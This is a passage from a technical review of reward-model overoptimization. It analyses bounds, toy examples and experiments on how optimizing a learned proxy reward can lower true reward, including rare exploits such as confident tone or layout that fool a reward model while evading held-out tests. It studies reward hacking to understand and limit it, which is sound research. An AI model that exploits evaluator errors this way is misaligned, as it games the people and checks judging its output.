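$$\text{gold gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} - \delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

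The two KL divergences belong to different policies, but the fitted formula uses the optimized policy's KL divergence in both places. Experiments don't measure the KL divergence of π_gold. The growth in overestimation is also an assumption, so the subtracted term isn't derived.

A more serious problem appears when we rewrite the bound before the assumption enters. The proxy gain equals KL(π_proxy‖π_ref)/λ + V_proxy, so the right side of the first inequality is just

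$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\lambda} + V_{\mathrm{gold}}.$$

Neither term can be negative, so the bound can never imply that gold reward falls below its starting level. V_gold never decreases as λ grows, and if the proxy reward is normal, the other term is λσ²/2. The bound then rises without limit as λ grows, even in the model that produces the quadratic formula exactly, where the true gold reward falls after d = 2.

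The version with δ can turn down where its assumption no longer holds. If the gold reward and an independent error are both normal with variance 1, the overestimation is λ/2 and the KL divergence of π_gold is λ²/2, so the assumption holds only up to λ = 1/δ. The bound is 2λ − δλ²/2, which peaks at λ = 2/δ, beyond that limit. Mroueh's statement that the result explains the dip in gold reward is therefore not justified.

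For best-of-n, Mroueh instead assumes that the proxy reward is never more than ε away from the gold reward. The gold gain then differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy, which measures how much probability has moved. This distance is at most 1 and reaches 0.992 at n = 1,000, so the bound soon levels off at 2ε. If the proxy reward rises without limit, the gold reward must eventually rise with it. The gold reward can fall and stay down only if the errors are unbounded or the proxy reward has a maximum. This result is sound, but ε must cover the largest error on any possible response, which can be far larger than the errors in a test set.

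### Omitted features and the geometry of policies

None of these models explains why the average gold reward would fall at high proxy scores. It may fall because the proxy leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world whose state has several valuable attributes, only some of which the proxy depends on. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

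They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimizer could take resources from an omitted attribute and use them to raise one that the proxy includes. The final state can still leave people better off than they were at the start. A further theorem gives the condition under which any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every utility level, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can be pushed to an extreme while overall utility stays above a fixed level.

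Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls, and it falls whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

To simplify, let the two counted attributes both equal x and the two omitted ones both equal y, with a minimum of zero. Using all the resources then means x² + y² = 50.

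| x | y | Proxy (2x) | Utility (2x + 2y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while utility peaks at x = 5 and ends below its starting value. Near the peak, utility is approximately a parabola in the proxy score, as the quadratic formula requires.

For a language model, the limited resource might be the length of a summary or the reader's attention. The limit hardly matters among ordinary responses, because a careless answer can improve in every respect at once, so the proxy correlates well with quality. Among the best responses, improving one attribute means giving up some of another. This tradeoff could plausibly make the correlation change sign near the top, but the theoretical model describes a state changing over time, not a distribution of responses. It also assumes that the proxy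 omits an attribute completely. When a reward model is trained on gold labels, those labels reflect the effects of every attribute in the training data, and the reward model may only underweight some of them.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains overoptimization geometrically, without assuming that the proxy omits an attribute. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The possible descriptions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and every reward is a linear function on it. Optimizing the proxy moves the policy across this shape in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face.

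A prompt with three possible responses is enough to show the effect. Let the proxy rewards of A, B and C be 0, 2 and 3, and their gold rewards 0, 2 and 0.5. The policies form a triangle, and the path of steepest ascent starts at its center:

| Point on the path | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| A has disappeared | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
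| End | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Both rewards are low for A, so both rise as A loses probability. Once A is gone, the only way to raise the proxy reward is to replace B with C, which lowers the gold reward. The tilted policy follows a smoother path through the same triangle, and its gold reward peaks at about 0.94 before falling to 0.5. It falls because optimization runs out of changes that raise both rewards, not because of a heavy tail or a change in the relation between the rewards.

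The angle between the proxy and gold rewards, viewed as directions in the polytope, measures how much they differ, and is about 65 degrees in the example. If the angle is below 90 degrees, both rewards almost always rise at first. If it is small enough, both are highest at the same corner, so the gold reward ends at its maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for declines in true reward in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and random transition systems. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them to create proxies at different angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This frequency doesn't carry over to reward models, because their errors come from training on comparisons and are not random directions. A language model also has so many possible responses that the proxy and the gold reward will rarely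 share the same best one, which is the favorable case of a common corner.

The geometric account explains how the proxy and gold rewards can agree early in optimization and disagree later, but it allows many different curves. The sizes and order of the turns depend on the rewards of all the responses, and the geometry gives no reason to expect a parabola in d rather than another hump-shaped curve.

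## What held-out accuracy guarantees after optimization

Developers normally test a reward model before optimizing against it by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons withheld from training that it orders correctly. Learning theory provides a related result, called a generalization bound: with enough training comparisons, the average error on new comparisons from the same distribution is probably below a stated level. If the reference policy wrote the responses in those comparisons, both results describe how well the reward model judges that policy's responses, and optimization then moves the policy away from the reference.

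A held-out comparison amounts to a best-of-2 experiment, since the reward model picks one of two responses. If their gold rewards are g₁ and g₂, best-of-2 gains half of |g₁ − g₂| over a random choice when the reward model picks correctly and loses the same amount when it doesn't. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of only 0.19 nats from the reference policy, while Gao and colleagues sampled up to about 10 nats. To estimate gold reward at that distance, we have to extrapolate from the error measured on the reference policy to a very different policy.

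### How much the average error can grow

Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the reference policy. The average reward error under the optimized policy is the reference average of w times the error z, and w itself averages 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi z - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,z = \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(w,z) \le \mathrm{sd}_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)\cdot \mathrm{sd}_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) = s\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

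The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz: a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence by definition, and s is the standard deviation of the error on ordinary responses, which a held-out test can estimate if gold scores are available. For best-of-n with distinct responses, the square root is

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{2n-1}},$$

or about √(n/2) for large n. The gold gain is therefore at least the proxy gain minus s times this factor.

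Suppose an exceptionally good reward model has normally distributed proxy scores with a standard deviation of 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the error were independent normal noise, the model would order 97% of random pairs correctly.

| n | Proxy gain | Largest possible extra error | Guaranteed gold gain | Gold gain with the error that is worst at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
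| 10 | 1.54 | 0.21 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.70 | 1.81 | 2.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.23 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.07 | −3.22 | −0.21 |

The guaranteed gain peaks near n = 100 and reaches zero near n = 2,400. With a more typical reward model, where independent normal noise lowers the accuracy to 75%, the error's standard deviation is 0.71 and the guaranteed gain is positive only up to n = 12, although the true gold gain rises indefinitely with n.

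The guaranteed gain rises and falls like the measured curves, but the resemblance is misleading. For large n, log n is close to d² + 1, so the subtracted term is about

$$1.17\,s\,e^{d^2/2}.$$

It grows exponentially in d², while the quadratic formula subtracts βd² and the reinforcement learning formula subtracts βd log d, so no choice of s makes it match either formula.

The guaranteed gains in the fourth column of the table also don't form the gold-reward curve of any single reward model. Each is a lower bound from Cauchy–Schwarz, which is an equality only when the error is proportional to w − 1, and w is different for every n. The worst error for n = 1,000 is about −0.0045 for nearly all responses and rises to 4.5 at the very top of the proxy ranking. The last column gives the gold-reward gain under this error for all four values of n. The gain equals the guarantee at n = 1,000 and exceeds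 it at the other three values, by 3 units at n = 10,000.

### The same bound for other policies

At a given KL divergence, the tilted policy has a much weaker guarantee than best-of-n. With normal proxy scores, the tilted policy's chi-squared divergence is exp(2d²) − 1, so the possible extra error grows like exp(d²). At 4 nats and s = 0.1, the extra error could reach 5.5 for the tilted policy and 0.85 for best-of-n. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by at most n, whereas the tilted policy has no such limit when scores are unbounded.

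For any policy, the chi-squared divergence is at least exp(KL) − 1. For a PPO run at 40 nats, its square root is therefore at least 480 million, and s would have to be below about two billionths to keep the possible extra error under 1. The chi-squared divergence counts every change in the policy, including harmless word choices that may account for some of those 40 nats. Without further assumptions, held-out error on the reference policy's responses therefore guarantees essentially nothing about a long PPO run.

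A sub-Gaussian assumption on the error changes the picture completely. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the Donsker–Varadhan argument that gave the square-root ceiling applies to it too, and the average error can't rise by more than s√2·d. For the tilted policy with normal proxy scores of standard deviation σ, this gives

$$\text{gold gain} \ge \sqrt2\,(\sigma-s)\,d,$$

a straight line that rises whenever s is below σ. For best-of-n with σ = 1 and s = 0.1, the guaranteed gains are 1.37, 2.24, 2.90 and 3.45 at the four values of n in the table. A pronounced hump can't fit above a floor like this. For the tilted policy's gold reward to return to its starting level at any distance, the error's sub-Gaussian parameter must be at least as large as that of the proxy.

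A held-out test estimates the standard deviation of the error, but the sub-Gaussian parameter can be far larger because it depends on rare, extreme errors.

### A rare exploit

Suppose that for 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, the gold reward is standard normal and the proxy equals it. The other 0.1% have a feature that the reward model scores too highly, perhaps a confident tone or a particular layout. These responses outscore all the others on the proxy, but their gold reward is 0, the average.

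Held-out accuracy barely changes. A random pair contains an exploit with probability 0.2%, so accuracy can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. It falls by only 0.1 points, because an average response really is better than half of the others.

Best-of-n selects an exploit whenever the sample contains one. Apart from a negligible correction, the average gold reward is therefore the expected maximum of n normal scores multiplied by 0.999ⁿ, the probability that the sample contains no exploits.

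| n | Probability of selecting an exploit | Average proxy-perfect gold reward | Actual gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 3.85 | about 0 |

The third column shows the gold reward best-of-n would achieve if the proxy were perfect. With exploits, gold reward peaks at about 2.28 near n = 130, or 3.9 nats. So gold reward can start to fall at 3.9 nats even when the reward model has 99.9% held-out accuracy. This is close to the turning point of 4 nats in the running example of the quadratic fit.

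This example comes close to the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. If the exploits have a proxy score of 5, which fewer than one in three million ordinary responses exceed, the error has a standard deviation of 0.158. At n = 1,000, the exploits produce 3.16 units of extra error, and the bound is 3.53. The straight-line floor doesn't apply to this error because its sub-Gaussian parameter is about 1.34, more than eight times its standard deviation.

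The derived curve still differs in shape from the published fits. Its gold reward falls from its peak to almost zero between d = 1.97 and d = 2.87, while a parabola with the same peak position would reach zero at d = 3.94. Averaging over prompts could make the fall more gradual if exploits are common on some prompts and extremely rare on others. The average gold reward at a given n would then be roughly 1.3d times the share of prompts whose exploit rate is still below 1/n. To reproduce the quadratic formula, that share would have to fall linearly with d. This explanation is a conjecture, but best-of-n data for individual prompts could test it. Averaging also can't take gold reward below its starting level unless the exploits are worse than average responses.

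### How large a held-out test would have to be

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any set of responses by at most n. If m held-out responses contain no exploit, then with 95% confidence the exploit rate is below about 3/m, so best-of-n selects an exploit with probability at most about 3n/m. Keeping this bound at or below 10% requires n to be at most about m/30.

Gao and colleagues held out 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 responses. By this rule, inspecting every response and finding no problems would cover best-of-n only up to about n = 670, but they sampled up to n = 60,000.

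Measuring accuracy alone is much less sensitive to exploits than inspecting each response. Suppose a proxy orders 75% of ordinary pairs correctly. In 10,000 comparisons, it would make about 2,500 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 43. If 0.1% of responses are exploits, they appear in about 20 of the comparisons and add roughly five mistakes, too few to detect in the total.

Generalization bounds have the same limit. For simple models, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training comparisons. The extra error under best-of-n can then be as large as a constant times √(n/N), so the largest n with a useful guarantee grows in proportion to N. Ten times as many comparisons therefore extend the guarantee by only log 10, or 2.3 nats. The measured turning point need not follow this rule, because it depends on the errors a reward model actually makes,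 not the worst ones it could make.

### Accurate estimates and bad choices

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove both halves of this story for a simplified reward model. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of D known features of the response, and that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, the usual training method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error of its score differences on the compared pairs is at most

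$$C\,\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}},$$

where C is a constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The bound measures error only in the directions in which the compared responses differed. It is also loose in practice, because γ shrinks exponentially with the range. If rewards can be as large as 5, the factor 1/γ² is about 22,600.

Their counterexample has four possible responses and two features that matter.

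| Response | First feature (true weight −1) | Second feature (true weight 0.1) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

The data contain N − 1 comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of B with C. B wins that single comparison 27% of the time, because labelers are noisy. When it does, the reward model gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring option chooses A or B instead of D and loses at least 1 unit of reward. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however many times labelers compare A with B. Zhu and colleagues state this for every N above 1, though their proof as written covers only N above 500.

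Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, because nearly all held-out comparisons would also be between A and B. Only the second feature matters in those comparisons, and the reward model estimates that feature's weight well.

Zhu and colleagues use pessimism, choosing the policy by a lower confidence limit on its reward instead of the estimate. In the example, the uncertainty about the second feature shrinks like 1/√N, but the uncertainty about the first never shrinks because only one comparison informs it. The penalty on A and B therefore stays large, and the loss falls like 1/√N. In general, the pessimistic policy does well if the comparisons cover the best policy's responses, even if they miss others that an optimizer might find. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

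They connect the failure of the unpessimistic policy to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, and suggest that a penalty for leaving the reference policy plays the role of pessimism. The first connection is fair for complete optimization. But the theorem compares only the end points of optimization, so it can't produce a turning point in d.

Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a broader version of the same contrast in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a fixed data distribution, a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. But for any fixed test error, some data distributions allow high regret, even when the policy is regularized.

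The favorable half guarantees little for language models, because the error can have a small standard deviation and still be very large on improbable responses. A response with probability p under the reference policy can have an error as large as s/√p without pushing the standard deviation above s. The highest-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found had a log probability of −1,339.70. To guarantee an error below 1 on that text, s would have to be below 10⁻²⁹⁰.

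### Rates for best-of-n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed guarantees for best-of-n. It assumes that the proxy and gold rewards both lie between 0 and some maximum R, and that the proxy has root-mean-square error s on the reference policy's responses. It compares best-of-n with a better policy, which can be chosen freely, such as one that always answers correctly. The better policy's coverage coefficient C is the ratio of its probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the better policy's responses. C equals 1 plus the better policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that produces only those answers, in the same relative proportions, has C = 4.

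Up to constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/s)}{n} + s\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term accounts for the risk that a small sample contains no response as good as the better policy's. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz term. Setting the two equal gives the best n, which scales as (C/s)^(2/3), and a shortfall that scales as C^(1/3)·s^(2/3).

Any method that only samples and scores responses has a shortfall of at least s√C/4 in some cases. With C = 10, s = 0.01 and R = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n has its best guarantee at n ≈ 100, where the shortfall is at most about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for an ideal method. Best-of-n does worse because n controls both how many good responses are sampled and how much the choice relies on extreme scores. If the better policy's probability ratio never exceeds some moderate limit, best-of-n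 matches the ideal method up to a logarithmic factor.

Huang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, on which they base their statement that best-of-n provably suffers from overoptimization. For every s and n, there is a case in which the shortfall is at least about s√n, so no better guarantee is possible at a given n. But the case may differ from one n to the next, as the worst error did in the Cauchy–Schwarz table, so the theorem doesn't give a single reward model whose gold reward declines like √n. For a fixed R, the shortfall can't exceed R, so the s√n term is uninformative once n reaches (R/s)², which is 100 for R = 1 and s = 0.1.

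### Regularizing with the chi-squared divergence

Huang and colleagues propose a method they call inference-time pessimism, which penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is an increasing function of the order-2 Rényi divergence, one of the penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested against heavy tails. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by

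$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{r-\lambda}{b}\Big),$$

where b is the strength of the penalty and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows linearly with the proxy reward, whereas the tilted policy's weight grows exponentially. To sample from this policy, the method draws n responses, estimates λ from their scores, and then accepts responses at random with probability proportional to their weights. A larger n only makes the approximation more exact. With the right b, the guaranteed shortfall matches the ideal rate s√C and doesn't grow with n.

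The rare exploit shows what the choice of penalty can do. With exploits at a proxy score of 5, we can compute the highest gold reward that each policy reaches before the exploits take over:

| Policy | Best setting | Share of exploits selected | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n ≈ 130 | 12% | 2.28 |
| Chi-squared penalty | b ≈ 0.022 | 15% | 2.06 |
| Tilted policy (KL penalty) | multiplier ≈ 1.3 | 22% | 1.01 |

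The tilted policy does badly because it must weight all scores by a single exponential. By the time it has raised ordinary responses by 1.3 standard deviations, it has multiplied the odds of an exploit relative to an average response by e^6.5, or about 665. A gold curve derived for the tilted policy can therefore also peak at less than half the height of the best-of-n curve for the same reward model.

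The chi-squared policy does slightly worse than well-tuned best-of-n here, but its gold reward stays at 2.06 however many responses one samples. Whether it overoptimizes depends on b instead of n. If b is too small, this policy also selects mostly exploits, and the right b depends on s and C, which developers usually don't know.

Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 responses per prompt and ran best-of-n and the chi-squared method with up to 8,192 of them. The methods differed most clearly on grade-school math problems with the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters). With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy, best-of-n ended 5.6% (±1.1) below the reference policy's accuracy, while the chi-squared method ended 0.9% above it. With the two largest reward models, both methods gained 12 to 13%, and best-of-n was slightly ahead. The comparison gives the chi-squared method an advantage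 because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best value of b but use a fixed n for best-of-n.

Errors that are independent of correctness can't push best-of-n below its starting level, so the 5.6% loss shows that this reward model's errors were related to whether the answers were correct.

### Soft best-of-n

Aminian and colleagues study soft best-of-n, a randomized selection rule that weakens best-of-n in a different way and that HedgeTune can also tune. The parameter β sets how strongly the rule favors high scores. They convert both rewards to ranks between 0 and 1, so a proxy that orders responses correctly counts as perfect even if its scale is wrong.

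They measure the quality of the proxy by a tilted error,

$$\varepsilon_\beta = \frac1\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\beta (g-r)^2}.$$

For β near zero this is the mean squared error, and for very large β it is the largest squared error on any response. The definition makes explicit that stronger optimization puts more weight on rare errors. For ordinary best-of-n, the limit of large β, their bound on the shortfall is

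$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty}\,\Big(\sqrt{C_r}+\sqrt{C_g}\Big) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{C_r-1}{n}\Big)},$$

where C_r and C_g are one over the reference probabilities of the responses with the highest proxy and gold reward. For finite β, ε_β replaces ε_∞ and the bound gains a term log(C_g)/β. A moderate β can therefore give a smaller bound than best-of-n.

Unlike the bound of Huang and colleagues, this one falls as n grows, so it can't have a turning point in n. It is also extremely loose. Aminian and colleagues illustrate it with rewards of 0 or 1 and a top response that has a 5% chance of appearing. Their formulas then give 9.3 for best-of-256 and at best about 5.2 for the soft version, even though the shortfall can't exceed 1. The bound would be far larger for a long answer whose best version has a tiny probability. Comparing the two bounds reveals little about the methods when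 both exceed the largest possible shortfall.

Their experiments are better evidence for softening. They generated up to 256 responses to adversarial safety prompts with a 1-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o judge harmlessness. Best-of-n kept improving with a strong reward model but declined at large n with a weak one. Soft best-of-n reduced the decline, though the plotted scores for the weak reward model span about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. Aminian and colleagues found that the chi-squared method performed about equally well in the same setting.

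### Whether accuracy predicts the optimized reward

Held-out tests may still be useful in practice, despite these worst cases. Real reward models may make similar kinds of errors on ordinary and extreme responses, in which case a better test score would go with a better policy after optimization.

Gao and colleagues expected this. They hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward of best-of-1,000 and called the result weak evidence for the hypothesis. A single value of n is a limited test of robustness. In the running example of the quadratic fit, gold reward at n = 1,000 is still 95% of its peak, so the plot would mostly compare peak heights and show little of the decline.

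Wen and colleagues measured the relation between accuracy and optimization results more directly with their ten reward models. For each pair of proxy and gold models, they divided the gold gain from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself with the same settings. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still have considerably different ratios. The correlations may also overstate how useful accuracy is in practice, because the differences in accuracy came from deliberately flipped labels, while developers usually choose among reward models with much closer accuracies.

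How well accuracy predicted results also depended on which comparisons went into the test. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the better response in each pair came from the middle of the gold ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top response with a middling one. The theory would suggest this, since PPO moves further from the reference policy and depends more on how the proxy orders good responses. Using more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget. Under best-of-n, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on math, while accuracy on any other category had at most 0.34. Under PPO, math accuracy hardly predicted math results (0.15).

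*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that its accuracy scores predict best-of-n results well, but that PPO results depend on whether the reward model and the policy derive from the same base model. Among the eight strong reward models that share a base with the policy, benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, yet the results after PPO all lie between 59.5 and 60.7. The model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best PPO result. Across these eight models, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and results works out to about 0.35 for best-of-n and −0.22 for PPO. Eight closely matched models are too few to establish either correlation, but these results give a developer no reason to pick the most accurate of them.

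Accuracy doesn't measure the size of score differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared several reward models with several starting policies and found that low accuracy and low reward variance could each hinder training. A reward model that gives nearly equal scores to all of a policy's responses provides only a weak signal for reinforcement learning, even if it ranks them correctly. In these experiments, a 2-billion-parameter reward model produced the highest variance and the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise as much. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the most effective either. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so variance can't affect it, which may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

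Some evaluations therefore measure the result of selection instead of pairwise accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a best-of-n score, the share of questions answered correctly when the reward model chooses among n responses. This tests the reward model on high-scoring responses that a random pair almost never contains, but only those likely to appear among n responses. In the rare-exploit example, the gold reward in a best-of-10 test would still be within 1% of what a perfect proxy achieves.

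## Testing a derived law against data

Most theories of overoptimization came after the curves they explain. Aouad and colleagues instead first derived a law for how gold reward depends on the number of training comparisons, then trained reward models to test it. Gao and colleagues had left the effect of data an open question because their α and β varied less smoothly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

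### A model of selection from limited data

The model starts with a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, regardless of its reward. The training data are M pairwise comparisons, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the future prompt. The reference policy chooses an admissible response without information about rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. An optimized policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed K nats.

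Aouad and colleagues prove that no such policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For a fixed p, the gain is therefore at most of order √min(K, log M). The √K bound is the square-root ceiling again, but the √(log M) bound needs a separate argument.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, the largest excess of gold reward over μ among the compared responses that are admissible, or zero if none exceeds μ. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all these responses. On average there are at most 2pM of them, and each exponential averages v = exp(t²σ²/2), which is at least 1. Together with Jensen's inequality, this gives

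$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}Z} \le \mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ} \le 1+2pMv \le (1+2pM)\,v.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by t leaves

$$\mathbb{E}Z \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This proof doesn't use the labels, so the bound would also hold for a policy that knew the exact gold reward of every compared response. The bound therefore limits only how good the best of about 2pM responses can be.

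To show that the law has the right form, Aouad and colleagues construct a case that approaches the bound. They take about √(2M) responses (774 for M = 300,000) and compare every pair once, which reveals the complete ranking. The optimized policy draws a random subset of at most e^K admissible responses and picks the highest-ranked. This uses at most K nats, and the gain is the expected maximum of that many normal rewards. If p = 1 and K is large, the gain at M = 300,000 is about 3.2σ, compared with an upper bound of 5.2σ.

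Aouad and colleagues say the two limits are within a factor of √2 of each other for large budgets. That holds if p stays fixed as M grows, but if p shrinks like M^(−0.4), the factor is about 2.4.

The same law holds for noisy Bradley–Terry labels, with a smaller constant in the lower bound. In this case, the construction ranks each response by its share of wins. The loss from ranking errors vanishes as M grows, but the proof's bound on this loss is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. If the noise reverses a third of the labels, the bound still exceeds a thousand standard deviations at M = 300,000.

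### The experiment

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Aouad and colleagues paired the responses to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained each proxy for one pass through its data.

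They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, they measured the gold reward of best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or 8.0 nats, and recorded the highest value. They did the same for the tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses. The noisy and clean labels differed in 33.6% of the comparisons.

For each setting, they fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gold rewards of ten proxies, using four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of variance each fit explains, for seven of the ten settings.

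| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | clean | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | clean | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
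| 4B | clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

√log M also fitted best in the other three settings, all with clean labels. Its R² was 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy with either method and 0.972 for the 4B proxy with best-of-n.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they provide much weaker evidence for choosing between √log M and log M. For the 0.6B proxy, the tests found no significant difference between the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the tests favored √log M for both larger proxies. The tests treat the 128 prompts as independent, but all of them share the same ten reward models. The p-values therefore don't account for chance variation in a training run, which would shift the results on every prompt together.

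It is hard to tell from data whether peak gold reward grows as log M or √log M. If it followed a + b log M exactly, without noise, a fit of a + b√log M to ten values of M spaced evenly in √log M, as for the 0.6B proxy, would still have an R² of 0.998. If the two curves agree at M = 600 and M = 300,000, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 300 million comparisons, the predicted rises from M = 600 would differ by only 14%.

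### How far the fit supports the theory

The experiment departs from the theoretical model's assumptions, in some cases fundamentally. The test prompts were new, so practically none of the test responses appeared in the training comparisons. In the theoretical model, a policy can gain nothing from such responses. The measured gains come from the reward model's ability to generalize from one response to another, which the theoretical model excludes by making all gold rewards independent. Aouad and colleagues use p, a rough measure of overlap between prompts, to represent this ability, but they don't estimate p.

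The predicted gain also depends on which pairs are compared. In the construction, every response is compared with every other, whereas in the experiment each response appeared in only one comparison. Under the model's assumptions, one win raises a response's expected gold reward by σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ, and no further data can raise it more. The gain would therefore never exceed 0.56σ, however large M was, so the model of Aouad and colleagues predicts no √log M growth for the comparisons they actually collected.

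The fitted formula also differs slightly from the derived one, which has p inside the logarithm and no constant a. Between the smallest and the largest dataset, the bound rises by a factor of 1.37 with p = 1 and 2.2 with p = 1/300. A free constant can absorb much of this difference. A stricter test would set a to zero and estimate p.

Increasing M also changed several things at once. The smallest dataset contained 2 prompts and gave the proxy a single parameter update, while the largest contained 1,000 prompts and gave it 500 updates. Gao and colleagues found that repeating the same comparisons barely helped, so the number of updates alone probably doesn't explain the growth, but the variety of prompts might. Collecting fewer comparisons on each of the 1,000 prompts would separate the effect of prompt variety from that of the number of comparisons.

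Gold rewards weren't normal either. Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores for four test prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. They take the good fit as a sign that the law is robust. But since the law seems to hold where its assumptions fail, the fit is also weak evidence for the mechanism. The result is best read as an empirical regularity, suggested by a simple model, that peak gold reward grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or slightly more slowly.

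### A plateau instead of a fall

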